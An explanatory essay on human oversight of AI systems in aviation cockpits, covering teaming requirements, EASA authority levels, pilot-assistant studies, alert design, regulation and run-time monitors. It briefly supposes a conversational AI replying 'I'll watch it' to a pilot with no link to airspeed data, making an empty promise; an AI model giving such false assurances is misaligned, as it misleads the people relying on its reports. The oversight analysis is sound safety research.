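*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out four requirements for people who coordinate an extended series of actions. A report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concentrates on three of them: mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another. The other, which Klein and colleagues put first, is an agreement they call the Basic Compact.

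The Basic Compact is a commitment, usually unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. For example, drivers rushing someone to hospital may turn on their hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal behaviour from them. Mutual predictability means each member can anticipate the others well enough to plan their own actions. Mutual directability means each member can redirect the others when priorities change.

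Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that team members share, and they have to keep repairing it. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called one of his staff, because the display couldn't show him whether that person had noticed the event. Pilots read mode changes aloud for much the same reason.

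The table applies these requirements to three kinds of equipment. The checklist assistant finds a procedure and tracks the completed steps. The conversational AI uses a language model, software that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer in ordinary speech. Both are generic examples.

| Requirement | Autopilot | Checklist assistant | Conversational AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic Compact | Sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but may compensate silently until then | Can report that it has no matching procedure | Can promise to help, but may not detect that it is failing |
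| Mutual predictability | A pilot who knows the modes can predict it, but it doesn't predict the pilot | The pilot can see the next step, and it assumes that the pilot will follow the list | It can infer some intentions from speech, but may answer a reworded question differently |
| Mutual directability | The pilot sets its targets, but it can't reorganise the pilot's work | The pilot can postpone a step, and it can point out an omitted one | Either can suggest a new plan, but it may misinterpret an instruction |
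| Common ground | The targets and modes on the displays | A record of which steps the crew have marked complete | It can discuss reasons, but a fluent reply doesn't show that it has the facts right |

The autopilot does reasonably well on half of each requirement. A pilot can predict and direct it, but it can barely predict or direct the pilot. The checklist assistant does a little better because it can detect an omission. It would still have had trouble on Qantas flight 32, where the crew chose not to transfer fuel, because it might not have distinguished a step they rejected for a good reason from one they forgot.

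Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact as people do. They imagined that some future systems might be team members the way a young child or a novice can be, with a literal-minded grasp of language. Language models have made the part about language look dated, but conversation is only part of the Compact. Suppose a pilot asks a conversational AI to watch the airspeed, and it replies "I'll watch it." A colleague who said that would be making a commitment, but a language model with no connection to the airspeed data would only be producing a plausible reply, and nobody would be watching the speed. Developers could prevent this by linking such requests to a real monitoring function and making the system refuse any it can't carry out.

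Klein and colleagues also point out that making a system more adaptable can make it less predictable. If an assistant gives fewer messages when the pilot is busy, for example, the pilot has to wonder whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that the assistant is withholding a message.

### The European levels

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, meaning the ability to make decisions without another member's approval. There are three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 is assistance to a person, level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and level 3 is advanced automation. The classification builds on the four functions of automation described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

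Suppose thunderstorms close the destination and three other airports are within range. The table works this diversion through the levels.

| EASA level | Who proposes an airport? | Who decides? | Who changes the route? | Who can override the AI system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A: augmentation | Pilot, using its weather and fuel predictions | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by ignoring the predictions |
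| 1B: assistance in deciding | AI system | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by rejecting the proposal |
| 2A: cooperation | Pilot or AI system | Pilot, or AI system under the pilot's direction | AI system | Pilot, at every decision and action |
| 2B: collaboration | Either | Either | Whichever has the task at the time | Pilot, at every action |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | AI system | AI system | AI system | A supervisor, for selected decisions, after an alert |
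| 3B: non-supervised automation | AI system | AI system | AI system | Nobody |

Level 2A covers two arrangements. In the first, the pilot picks the airport and the system enters the route and starts the turn. In the second, the system decides and the pilot can cross-check and cancel the decision. EASA's example of the second is a system that continues an automatic landing at the decision height unless the pilot chooses to go around. The Merlin Labs system, which turned the aircraft when the test pilot said "authorize", resembles the first.

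At level 2A the developers fix in advance who does what. At level 2B the pilot and the system can reassign tasks during the flight, so they need a shared picture of the situation and a good way to communicate. EASA calls this picture "shared situation awareness" for convenience, though it notes that software has a "situation representation" rather than awareness. Its example of a 2B system is a virtual co-pilot that negotiates in ordinary language. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, puts the critical threshold between 2A and 2B because today's airline cockpits have nothing like 2B.

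In another of EASA's 2B examples, the pilot and the AI system share a descent. The system manages the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. These tasks affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up and the system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes. Once it has done both as far as it can, it can't hold the speed unless the pilot raises the nose. The system would need to tell the pilot before it reaches that point, as a good human colleague would.

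The boundaries between levels aren't always clear. Under EASA's text on level 1B, the pilot alone carries out the chosen action, but a note beside it allows some automatic action at level 1. When in doubt, a developer is supposed to assume the higher level. A system's level reflects the most it can do, so it stays the same throughout a flight. A virtual co-pilot, for example, is still level 2B while it is only displaying the weather.

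The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a wider dispute about such scales. Critics say the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of tasks and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that the scales make vague terms such as "semi-autonomous" precise and help researchers study how automation affects people. EASA's scheme partly avoids the complaint about fixed tasks, since level 2B allows tasks to move between pilot and system. But it doesn't rank systems by how well they work in a team, because systems at level 3B have the most authority and need no teamwork with a pilot.

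A system can be classed at a high level and still be far from approval. Issue 02 states that EASA will initially reject machine learning based on labelled examples in components that need either of the two highest levels of software assurance. That would probably exclude a virtual co-pilot whose errors could directly cause a crash.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and logic. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

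### Is "team member" the wrong name?

Some researchers object to calling any of these systems a team member. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should build powerful tools that people control, rather than systems that imitate human teammates. The objection has three parts, some stronger than others.

The claim that "team member" misdescribes the technology is largely right. An AI system doesn't want the flight to arrive safely and loses nothing if it doesn't. Even at level 2A, which EASA's Issue 02 classifies as teaming, the system is closer to a capable tool than to a colleague, because it helps the pilot towards the pilot's own goal and doesn't need a shared understanding of the situation.

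The worry about trust is plausible but harder to establish. The EUROCONTROL paper warns that people using an advanced language model can feel as if they are dealing with a person, and that this could matter where safety is at stake. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague might assume that it would speak up about anything odd. But the system's fluent speech could make it seem like a colleague whatever the manual calls it. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to describe the same assistant to pilots in two different ways and compare how often they checked it.

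The most serious part is about responsibility. At level 2, EASA holds the human user accountable for the operation, but at level 2B that person has only partial authority. Suppose the AI system selects a diversion airport while the pilot is dealing with a fire, and the choice turns out badly. The pilot is accountable for the system's decision but may have had only a few seconds to notice it. Calling the system a team member makes it sound as though it shares the blame, but only people and organisations can answer for the result. EASA expects level 3 to require new thinking about accountability. Changing the name wouldn't solve the problem, which comes from giving the software authority.

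The reply to the objection is that someone has to design the coordination, whatever the equipment is called. Klein and colleagues criticised the advice to build automation that people barely notice. They thought that people need to understand the machine as a participant in the activity, so it has to show its targets, its limits and what it will do next. The word "tool" can mislead too. People expect a tool to stay as they left it, so thinking of the autothrottle as a tool would not have protected the crew of Asiana flight 214, where it changed mode after the pilot pulled the levers back.

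The objectors are probably right that "team" is the wrong word, and their opponents are probably right that the four requirements are worth meeting. Designers could drop the word and keep all four requirements as engineering goals. EASA's recent wording has moved slightly in this direction. Issue 02 used "teaming" for level 2, while EASA's 2026 announcement and conference paper both call it cooperation and collaboration. Neither gives a reason for the change.

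### Help that has to be checked

Klein and colleagues include the cost of coordination among their ten challenges. Members of a team spend time signalling, explaining and monitoring each other, and this can use up what they gain by sharing the work. For a cockpit assistant, the simplest version is:

*time saved = time for the tasks it takes over − time to instruct it, take in its output and check the result*

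In the engine failure timeline, the pilot monitoring had 80 seconds of work to do in one minute. If an assistant called the controller and assessed the second alert, the pilot would have 24 seconds less work, and the remaining 56 seconds would fit in the minute. But if the pilot spent ten seconds on each task instructing and checking the assistant, the total would rise to 76 seconds, and the pilot would be overloaded again. This assistant would be another case of clumsy automation, helping mainly when the pilot has time to spare.

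Skipping the checks would save the full 24 seconds but would mean accepting any errors the assistant makes. A fall in workload may just mean that people have stopped checking, so a trial has to measure both workload and errors.

### An assistant for startled pilots

HAIKU, a European research project, has developed prototypes of two cockpit assistants, according to the EUROCONTROL paper. One helps a single pilot recover from a startling event by directing them to the instruments that matter for the emergency, and the pilot remains in charge. The other helps a crew choose a new airport by weighing factors such as runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections, and the crew negotiate with it over the best option.

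Startled pilots sometimes forget the routines they have learned. Software that starts the guidance would spare them from having to remember, but they would still have to take it in while startled. The disruption usually lasts about 20 seconds, according to the paper, so a prompt that needs much reading could take up most of the time when it is meant to help. It could also distract the pilot from flying, as the COOL routine seems to have done. Highlighting one display would presumably distract less than a spoken explanation.

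An AI assistant also has to highlight the right display. On Air France flight 447, an assistant that kept directing the pilots to the airspeed, or that relied on the blocked airspeed probes, could have made their confusion worse. It might have helped a great deal if it had shown them that the nose was too high.

Licensed pilots and controllers have taken part in simulations with HAIKU's prototypes, but the paper evaluates a set of 165 design requirements that the project applied to the two cockpit assistants and a control tower assistant. According to the paper, the design teams found this approach acceptable. That finding is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether the assistants reduce a pilot's workload or help a startled pilot recover sooner.

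### AdaptiveCoPilot's mixed results

Wen and colleagues measured workload and errors in their trial of AdaptiveCoPilot, the brain-sensing guidance system. Each of the eight pilots went through nine Black Hawk helicopter preflight procedures with the checklist alone, with guidance that switched randomly between text, sound and pictures, and with adaptive guidance.

A language model chose the adaptive guidance. When the sensors indicated overload, it was instructed to show only essential information, mostly as pictures, such as a ghostly hand pointing to the correct switch. When they indicated underload, it was instructed to add detail and use more than one form of guidance.

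| Measure | Adaptive guidance against the checklist alone | Adaptive guidance against random guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

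The paper's analysis doesn't support the claim in its abstract and conclusion that AdaptiveCoPilot led to faster completion. Average times were shorter with adaptive guidance, but the difference from the checklist alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Pilots also made about 36 percent fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance.

The system seems to have improved one measure of workload but made performance worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots became complacent and followed the prompts with less thought. If so, the better working memory readings aren't clearly a benefit, because the pilots may have been doing less of the checking the checklist requires.

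The comparison with random guidance is the most informative, because it shows what the brain sensor added. The sensor helped with working memory but not with attention, and perception was better when the system ignored it. The language model apparently had trouble distinguishing attention problems from perception problems, which made it hard to choose suitable guidance for either. The brain data were also incomplete, because technical faults made some sessions from two of the eight pilots unusable.

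AdaptiveCoPilot also gave its users more to check. In every version, an alert sent the pilot to a separate error display, and some of the alerts were false because the software had lost track of the pilot's actions. The researchers excluded false alerts from the error counts, but a pilot in a real cockpit would still have to deal with them. Nobody tested the system at a busy moment in flight. Two experienced Black Hawk pilots who tried it thought it would suit training better than regular flying.

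Stanford researchers and the US Air Force have worked with 24 test-pilot students who flew with an AI assistant. Twenty-four trained pilots could give a much better estimate of the assistant's effect than eight, if the study compares errors and workload with and without it, at both busy and quiet moments.

### Briefing people about an AI teammate

A pilot who knows an assistant's weaknesses should be able to check it selectively. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a briefing produces this benefit. Sixty people recruited at a university, all with some video game experience, took part in a simulated surveillance mission. Each controlled one aircraft, and a software agent flew another. Together they had to identify targets and the weapons those targets carried. Identifying weapons meant flying within their range, and the agent's aircraft could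 withstand more damage than the participant's.

Twenty people read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 practised with it for one round, and the last 20 learned only how to give it commands.

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 |
| Commands only | 1,275 | 236 |

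The preparation changed people's behavior but barely affected their performance. Both prepared groups were quicker to give the agent the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made good use of its tougher aircraft. But many people who had read the document became too cautious and left all of that work to the agent, so they could not earn the bonus for finishing early. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Most participants found the agent's exact formulas too complicated to use during the game.

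Preparation didn't reduce workload either. The people who had practised with the agent reported significantly more effort and frustration than the others. Seven participants gave the agent so many detailed commands that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round. Everyone worked with the agent, so the experiment didn't test whether having it reduced workload compared with flying alone.

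The participants were not pilots, and the agent followed hand-written rules, so its behaviour was easier to describe than a learned system's would be. Even so, the results suggest what a crew briefing should contain. Participants valued knowing how the agent chose its next move and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free practice. Practice also seems important for trust. Six people who had not practised with the agent said they avoided its automatic mode because they didn't understand it, so working with an AI "teammate" evidently doesn't make everyone too trusting.

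### Recommending an answer or supporting the pilot's reasoning

An assistant that recommends an airport leaves the pilot to work backwards from the answer, looking for reasons to accept or reject it. An assistant can instead help the pilot reason forwards, for example by showing early in the flight that the weather at one airport is getting worse and that another has a short runway. The pilot then reaches a decision with most of the checking already done.

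*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared these approaches in a study of 32 professional pilots who had to handle diversions. Support for forward reasoning, which the paper called "continuous support", helped pilots think about matters beyond what the system covered. Pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, but continuous support could also break down.

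In NASA's generator-failure experiment, a recommendation to divert to Grand Junction would have corrected the lone pilots' poor choice of Denver. A display comparing the airports would also have helped pilots if a recommendation was wrong, by giving them the evidence to reject it.

FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, takes the forward approach. Ryan reports that it organises information, compares options and identifies uncertainty, and that the company says the pilot remains the decision-maker. It was one of ten finalists, out of 50 entries, in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. Neither the claims about its design nor its place as a finalist is evidence that crews make better decisions with it.

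Continuous support works best when pilots have minutes to make a decision. The assistant shows its evidence throughout the flight, so pilots can check it during quiet periods, when they have capacity to spare, and have much less to check when they decide. This support would be useless in a near collision, when a pilot has no time to compare options.

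## What a person needs to oversee an AI system reliably

A crew choosing a new airport may have minutes to check an AI system's advice, but if the system is flying the aircraft, the pilot may have only seconds to notice and correct a fault. Oversight means watching a system while having the ability and authority to correct or stop it in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet for oversight to reduce risk.

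| Condition | What the person needs | A flight-deck failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | An action that would change the outcome | The Ethiopian 302 crew apparently cut off the trim motor, but the first officer said the hand wheel was not working |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the right action | The Lion Air 610 pilots had not read about MCAS in their manuals, and most of the alerts suggested other faults |
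| Self-control | Command of their own attention and actions | A captain froze on an approach and did not respond to the first officer's warnings |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard |

Some controls only seem to give a person causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. The Lion Air first officer's control column was nearly one, because pulling on it could not stop MCAS from trimming the nose further down.

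A person's self-control can fail through no fault of their own. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective, and the remedy is to redesign the job. Pilots rarely intend harm in the way the Germanwings co-pilot did. Conflicting roles are a more common problem, such as when a pilot who wants to land on schedule also has to judge whether the approach is safe enough to continue.

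These conditions come from a philosophical argument, not an experiment, so they show where to look for weaknesses but not how often a typical crew meets all four at once.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a pilot who is accountable on paper for an AI system's decisions is not morally responsible for a fault they could not have seen or stopped. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than people with a choice. But feelings of responsibility don't measure how well someone oversees a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the overseer's work meaningful and satisfying, partly to encourage suitable intentions. That advice comes from design workshops and theories of work,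 which can't show whether such overseers catch more errors.

### The time budget

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. A pilot might have too few seconds to understand a warning, or the option to override the system might disappear too soon. On the flight deck, it helps to state the time limit separately:

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available*

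The time available runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when the pilot's action would still work.

Suppose an AI system flying an approach wrongly steepens the descent to 1,800 feet per minute, or 30 feet per second, at 300 feet above the ground. Once the pilot pulls up, the aircraft loses another 90 feet before it stops descending. The pilot therefore has to pull up within the first 210 feet, or seven seconds. The times below are invented, except for the surprise delay.

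| | Pilot expects a fault | Fault surprises the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the steeper descent | 2.0 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Understand that the system is wrong | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Decide to take over | 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| Disconnect the system and pull up | 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| Surprise delay | None | 2.1 seconds |
| **Total** | **5.5 seconds** | **7.6 seconds** |
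| Time available | 7.0 seconds | 7.0 seconds |

The surprised pilot is 0.6 seconds too late. The 2.1-second delay is how much later, on average, pilots responded to the unannounced stalls than to the announced ones in Landman's experiment, and distraction caused part of it. If the same fault began at 3,000 feet, the pilot would have 97 seconds, and the delay would hardly matter.

Average response times are an unsafe basis for calculating whether pilots will have enough time to respond to a fault. If the time available just covers the average response, roughly half of responses may come too late. A manufacturer needs to know how long slow responses take in tests with pilots who don't know that a fault is coming.

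Designers can save pilots time by giving them one action that works whatever the cause of the fault. A pilot who can safely disconnect the system and climb away does not have to diagnose the fault first. This is especially useful with a learned system, whose behaviour may be impossible to explain during the flight. But the action has to work for every fault it is meant to cover. Disconnecting the autopilot would not have stopped MCAS, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand.

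The time budget also affects whether a system should wait for the pilot's approval or act unless the pilot vetoes it. If the pilot has five seconds to veto an action, neither pilot in the table could object in time. If the system has to wait for approval, a slow pilot delays its action instead of letting a bad one through. A veto makes more sense when doing nothing is the greater danger, as in a near collision.

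### Alerts that are nearly always false

An alert can shorten the time a pilot needs to detect a fault, but only if the pilot takes it seriously. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and the alert sounds for 99 percent of faults and 1 percent of healthy cases. In a million checks, it would sound for 99 real faults and 9,999 healthy cases, so only about 1 percent of alerts would indicate a real fault.

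| | Alert sounds | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is:

*99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098, or about 1 percent*

The alerting system is right 99 percent of the time whether or not there is a fault, but cases without a fault are so common that it produces far more false alerts than real ones. The crew would have to investigate about 102 alerts to find one fault, which would take 34 minutes at 20 seconds per alert.

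In a 1995 laboratory study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. Pilots who behaved that way would ignore this alert almost every time, because it is false 99 percent of the time. However, false alerts don't always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues studied conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres in 2009 and found little sign that controllers had learned to ignore real alerts, even though 47 percent of all the alerts were false. This may be partly because controllers can check such an alert against the traffic on their screens. The pilots' alert is also a much harder test because it is false far more often.

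When this alert stays silent, it is wrong only once in about 990,000 cases, so a crew would have good reason to rely on that silence. They would then probably miss the one fault it fails to detect, the kind of omission researchers attribute to automation bias.

Designers can reduce false alerts in several ways, with different costs.

| Design | Faults missed, out of 100 | False alerts per million checks | Alerts that are real |
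| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original alert | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Less sensitive alert that catches 90% of faults and sounds in 0.1% of healthy cases | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two independent detectors that both have to agree | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alerts | 2 | 1,000 | 9% |

Requiring two detectors to agree gives the best result, but most of the gain disappears if they often make the same mistake. This could easily happen if they use the same sensor or learned from the same data.

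Another option is to check only when a fault is reasonably likely. If one case in 100 has a fault, half of the original alerts are real. Designers can also grade alerts by how likely or urgent the problem is. Airliners' collision avoidance systems usually alert pilots to nearby traffic before issuing an instruction to manoeuvre, so pilots have time to prepare but don't have to act on every possible conflict.

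### Showing the system's mode and next action

The flight mode annunciator shows the active mode, but pilots often miss when the mode changes. Sklar and Sarter tested vibration as an extra cue in a 1999 simulator study. Pilots detected more unexpected mode changes and responded faster when they felt a vibration than when they had only the visual display.

Such a cue speeds up detection but does not show the pilot what the aircraft will do next. A display of the planned path would help with that. In the approach example, a line ending short of the runway could have warned the pilot before the descent steepened. The display has to use the same plan the system is following. It can't reveal a fault that makes the aircraft depart from that plan, so pilots also need to see the actual path beside it.

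### Showing uncertainty

An AI system can show the pilot when its answer is uncertain. In a 2006 study, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots in a simulator an aid that advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

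Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence for confidence scores as inconsistent, but they also cite a more promising approach in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system can act on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they chose from such a set. A diversion assistant could offer two airports when it can't determine which is better, although the right airport is harder to define than the right label for a picture.

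A more serious problem is that a learned system can give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions unlike those it was trained on. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system may invent an answer at the limits of its intended conditions without alerting the user. A separate check that compares the current conditions with those limits would be safer than relying on the system's own confidence.

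### Ranking alerts

Ranking alerts by urgency helps a crew decide faster what to do first. This helped the crew of Qantas flight 32, but they still had about 50 minutes of procedures to work through. Support for ranking comes mainly from accidents like this one, so there is little evidence of how much time it saves.

Grouping alerts by cause might save the crew time. On the 737 MAX flights, a single message naming the faulty sensor could have replaced the separate warnings and saved several minutes of diagnosis. However, an AI system that grouped two unrelated faults would hide one of them, so the crew should still be able to see the original alerts.

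### Handing over early and gradually

Much of the evidence on handovers comes from driving simulators. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but they generally handled the situation worse. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation switched off. These figures don't carry over to aircraft, because pilots have different training and controls, but they suggest that a person can take hold of the controls well before they have full control of the situation.

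To hand over early, the system must detect that it is approaching its limits. Unlike the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006, it should warn the crew while it can still fly the aircraft, then keep flying while the pilot checks the speed, the power and the controls.

During a gradual handover, responsibility can also become unclear. Both co-pilots on Air France flight 447 moved their sticks at the same time near the end of the flight. A pilot and an AI system could similarly work against each other, so the display has to show who controls what, and one clear action should give the pilot full control.

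### Keeping the person active

Regular manual work can reduce the complacency that develops during long periods of monitoring. In a 1996 laboratory study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who temporarily took back an automated monitoring task were better at detecting automation failures afterwards than those who had not.

On an airliner, the system could ask the pilot to fly part of a quiet climb by hand, or to estimate the fuel remaining at the destination before it shows its own figure. The estimate also gives the pilot something to compare with the system's answer. Such tasks would be hazardous at busy times, so the pilot needs to be able to decline them.

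### When explanations add work or misplaced trust

Having an AI system explain every recommendation may not address pilots' main concern. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) report that when researchers interviewed professional pilots, the pilots worried less about transparency than about the AI responding badly to a complex situation and adding to their work when they were already busy. In a follow-up study, pilots said they would not trust the AI blindly, but they also did not want to review every recommendation. These positions are hard to combine, because a pilot who doesn't review every recommendation has no obvious way to find the wrong ones.

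Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In a 2021 study of several decision tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Zhang and Reicherts describe two further studies in which people relied on recommendations fairly well when decisions were easy but too much when they were difficult. Someone who does not know the answer has little to check an explanation against. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period.

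Supporting the pilot's own reasoning seems to work better than giving recommendations. In the diversion study, airline pilots used a continuously updated table of airports in which the AI highlighted possible limitations. They over-relied on the AI less with this table than with recommendations, and took about as long to decide.

Another way to protect a person's judgement is to withhold the AI's answer until they have formed their own. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which forcing people to think before deciding partly reduced the influence of the system's answer, although people liked the system less. In a related test by Zhang and Reicherts, people who explained their own investment plan before receiving feedback achieved slightly better diversified portfolios than those who got direct recommendations, but preferences were evenly split. Zhang and Reicherts also warn that advice can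 come too late, after someone has settled on a plan. Writing out a plan would be impractical in an emergency, but in the cruise a crew could name their preferred alternate airport before seeing the system's choice.

An explanation therefore has to save more time than it takes to read. In the approach example, "runway sensor disagrees with altimeter" might be worth showing. A paragraph about how the system estimated its height would use up the seven seconds.

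### What the European proposal asks for

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a non-binding draft for public comment. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2).

EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. These aims correspond to epistemic access and causal power. The proposal would also require organisations to define the conditions a system is meant for, monitor its performance in service and keep records that investigators can trace. Safety-related systems could not keep learning during operation, so developers would have to train them offline and introduce changes through a controlled process. This would also help pilots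 oversee a system, because their knowledge of it would go out of date if its behaviour changed from one flight to the next.

EASA intended to base the new rules on its Concept Paper. The human-factors chapter in Issue 02 of the paper covers explanations during operation, teaming, interface style, and error and failure management. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show over-reliance moving from the ethics guidance to human factors. This move is sensible because designers can measure and reduce over-reliance. Loss of skills remains a separate ethical objective in the slides.

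EASA's 2026 conference paper acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question, but an applicant could answer it with an optimistic assumption, as Boeing did when it assumed a four-second response time. The answer would be more reliable if authorities required response times measured in surprised pilots.

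Ryan reported that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. Unmanned Airspace had expected the second proposal, which adapts the framework to each area of aviation, during 2026. Until that work is complete, aircraft manufacturers cannot tell from the framework exactly what they must demonstrate.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and opposes giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its position would exclude much of level 2. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035, so the disagreement may not affect airliners for some time.

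### How Article 14 reaches the cockpit

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output and override or stop it. The overseer must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

For AI systems on airliners, a manufacturer would have to satisfy aviation rules that reflect Article 14, because the article does not apply to those systems directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists responding to those requirements as its first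 objective.

This indirect route has advantages. Article 14 mentions a stop button that halts a system in a safe state, which suits a factory robot better than an aircraft in flight. Aviation rules can instead specify, for example, a return to a simpler autopilot mode with enough time for the pilot to take over. They can also set time limits, which Article 14 does not. Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers knowledge and power most fully. Under it, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions alone don't reliably prevent it.

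### The US regulator's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan and not a regulation, proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on existing aviation safety requirements where possible. It separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because systems that continue to learn would need a different approach to safety assurance. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility remains with people.

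US rules for airliners already cover part of what Article 14 requires. Crew equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and be designed to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Alerting systems must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. These rules apply whether or not the equipment uses AI, and Europe's airworthiness standards contain similar ones.

Europe is writing a general framework for AI and then adapting it to aviation, while the FAA started from its existing safety rules. The two approaches differ less in practice than in legal form. Both require some way to show that a pilot can predict a machine-learning system well enough to intervene.

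### When a loop is too fast or too opaque

Some researchers doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. Sterz and colleagues describe one criticism that resembles Bainbridge's objection to having people check a computer that does the job better than they do.

Some systems act too fast for a person to oversee each action. Fly-by-wire computers adjust the control surfaces many times a second, so no pilot could approve each movement. This is acceptable because engineers check the control rules before the aircraft enters service, and the pilot oversees the resulting flight path. A learned controller is harder to justify in the same way, because engineers can't test every situation it might meet.

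Understanding how a system reached its result matters less when the pilot has another way to check it. A pilot can compare a proposed descent point with the rule of three miles per thousand feet without knowing how the system calculated it. No such rule exists for choosing the safest airport in bad weather, and the consequences of a poor choice may appear only when it is too late to change, so the pilot needs to see the evidence behind the system's recommendation.

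The objection therefore applies to some loops but not to all oversight. Where a person can't judge each action in time, designers have three main alternatives, which they can combine.

**Limits set in advance.** A simple program outside the AI system can block commands beyond a fixed limit. If it limited the descent in the approach example to 1,000 feet per minute near the ground, the aircraft would take 12.6 seconds to descend the same 210 feet. The surprised pilot would still have to correct the fault, but would have five seconds to spare. Limits depend on sensors, however, and Air France flight 447 lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings failed. A fixed limit could also block an unusual manoeuvre that the aircraft needs to survive.

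**Independent monitors.** In run-time assurance, a simple monitor watches a complex system and switches to a simpler backup before the aircraft becomes unsafe. Engineers can check the monitor and backup thoroughly even if they can't do the same for the AI system. Suppose the AI system fails once in 1,000 flights and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million flights. But if 1 percent of the AI system's failures come from a bad sensor that also stops the monitor from detecting them, both fail together about once in 91,000 flights. The monitor also needs a backup action that is safe in the aircraft's current situation, since levelling off may be safe over the ocean but not in front of a mountain.

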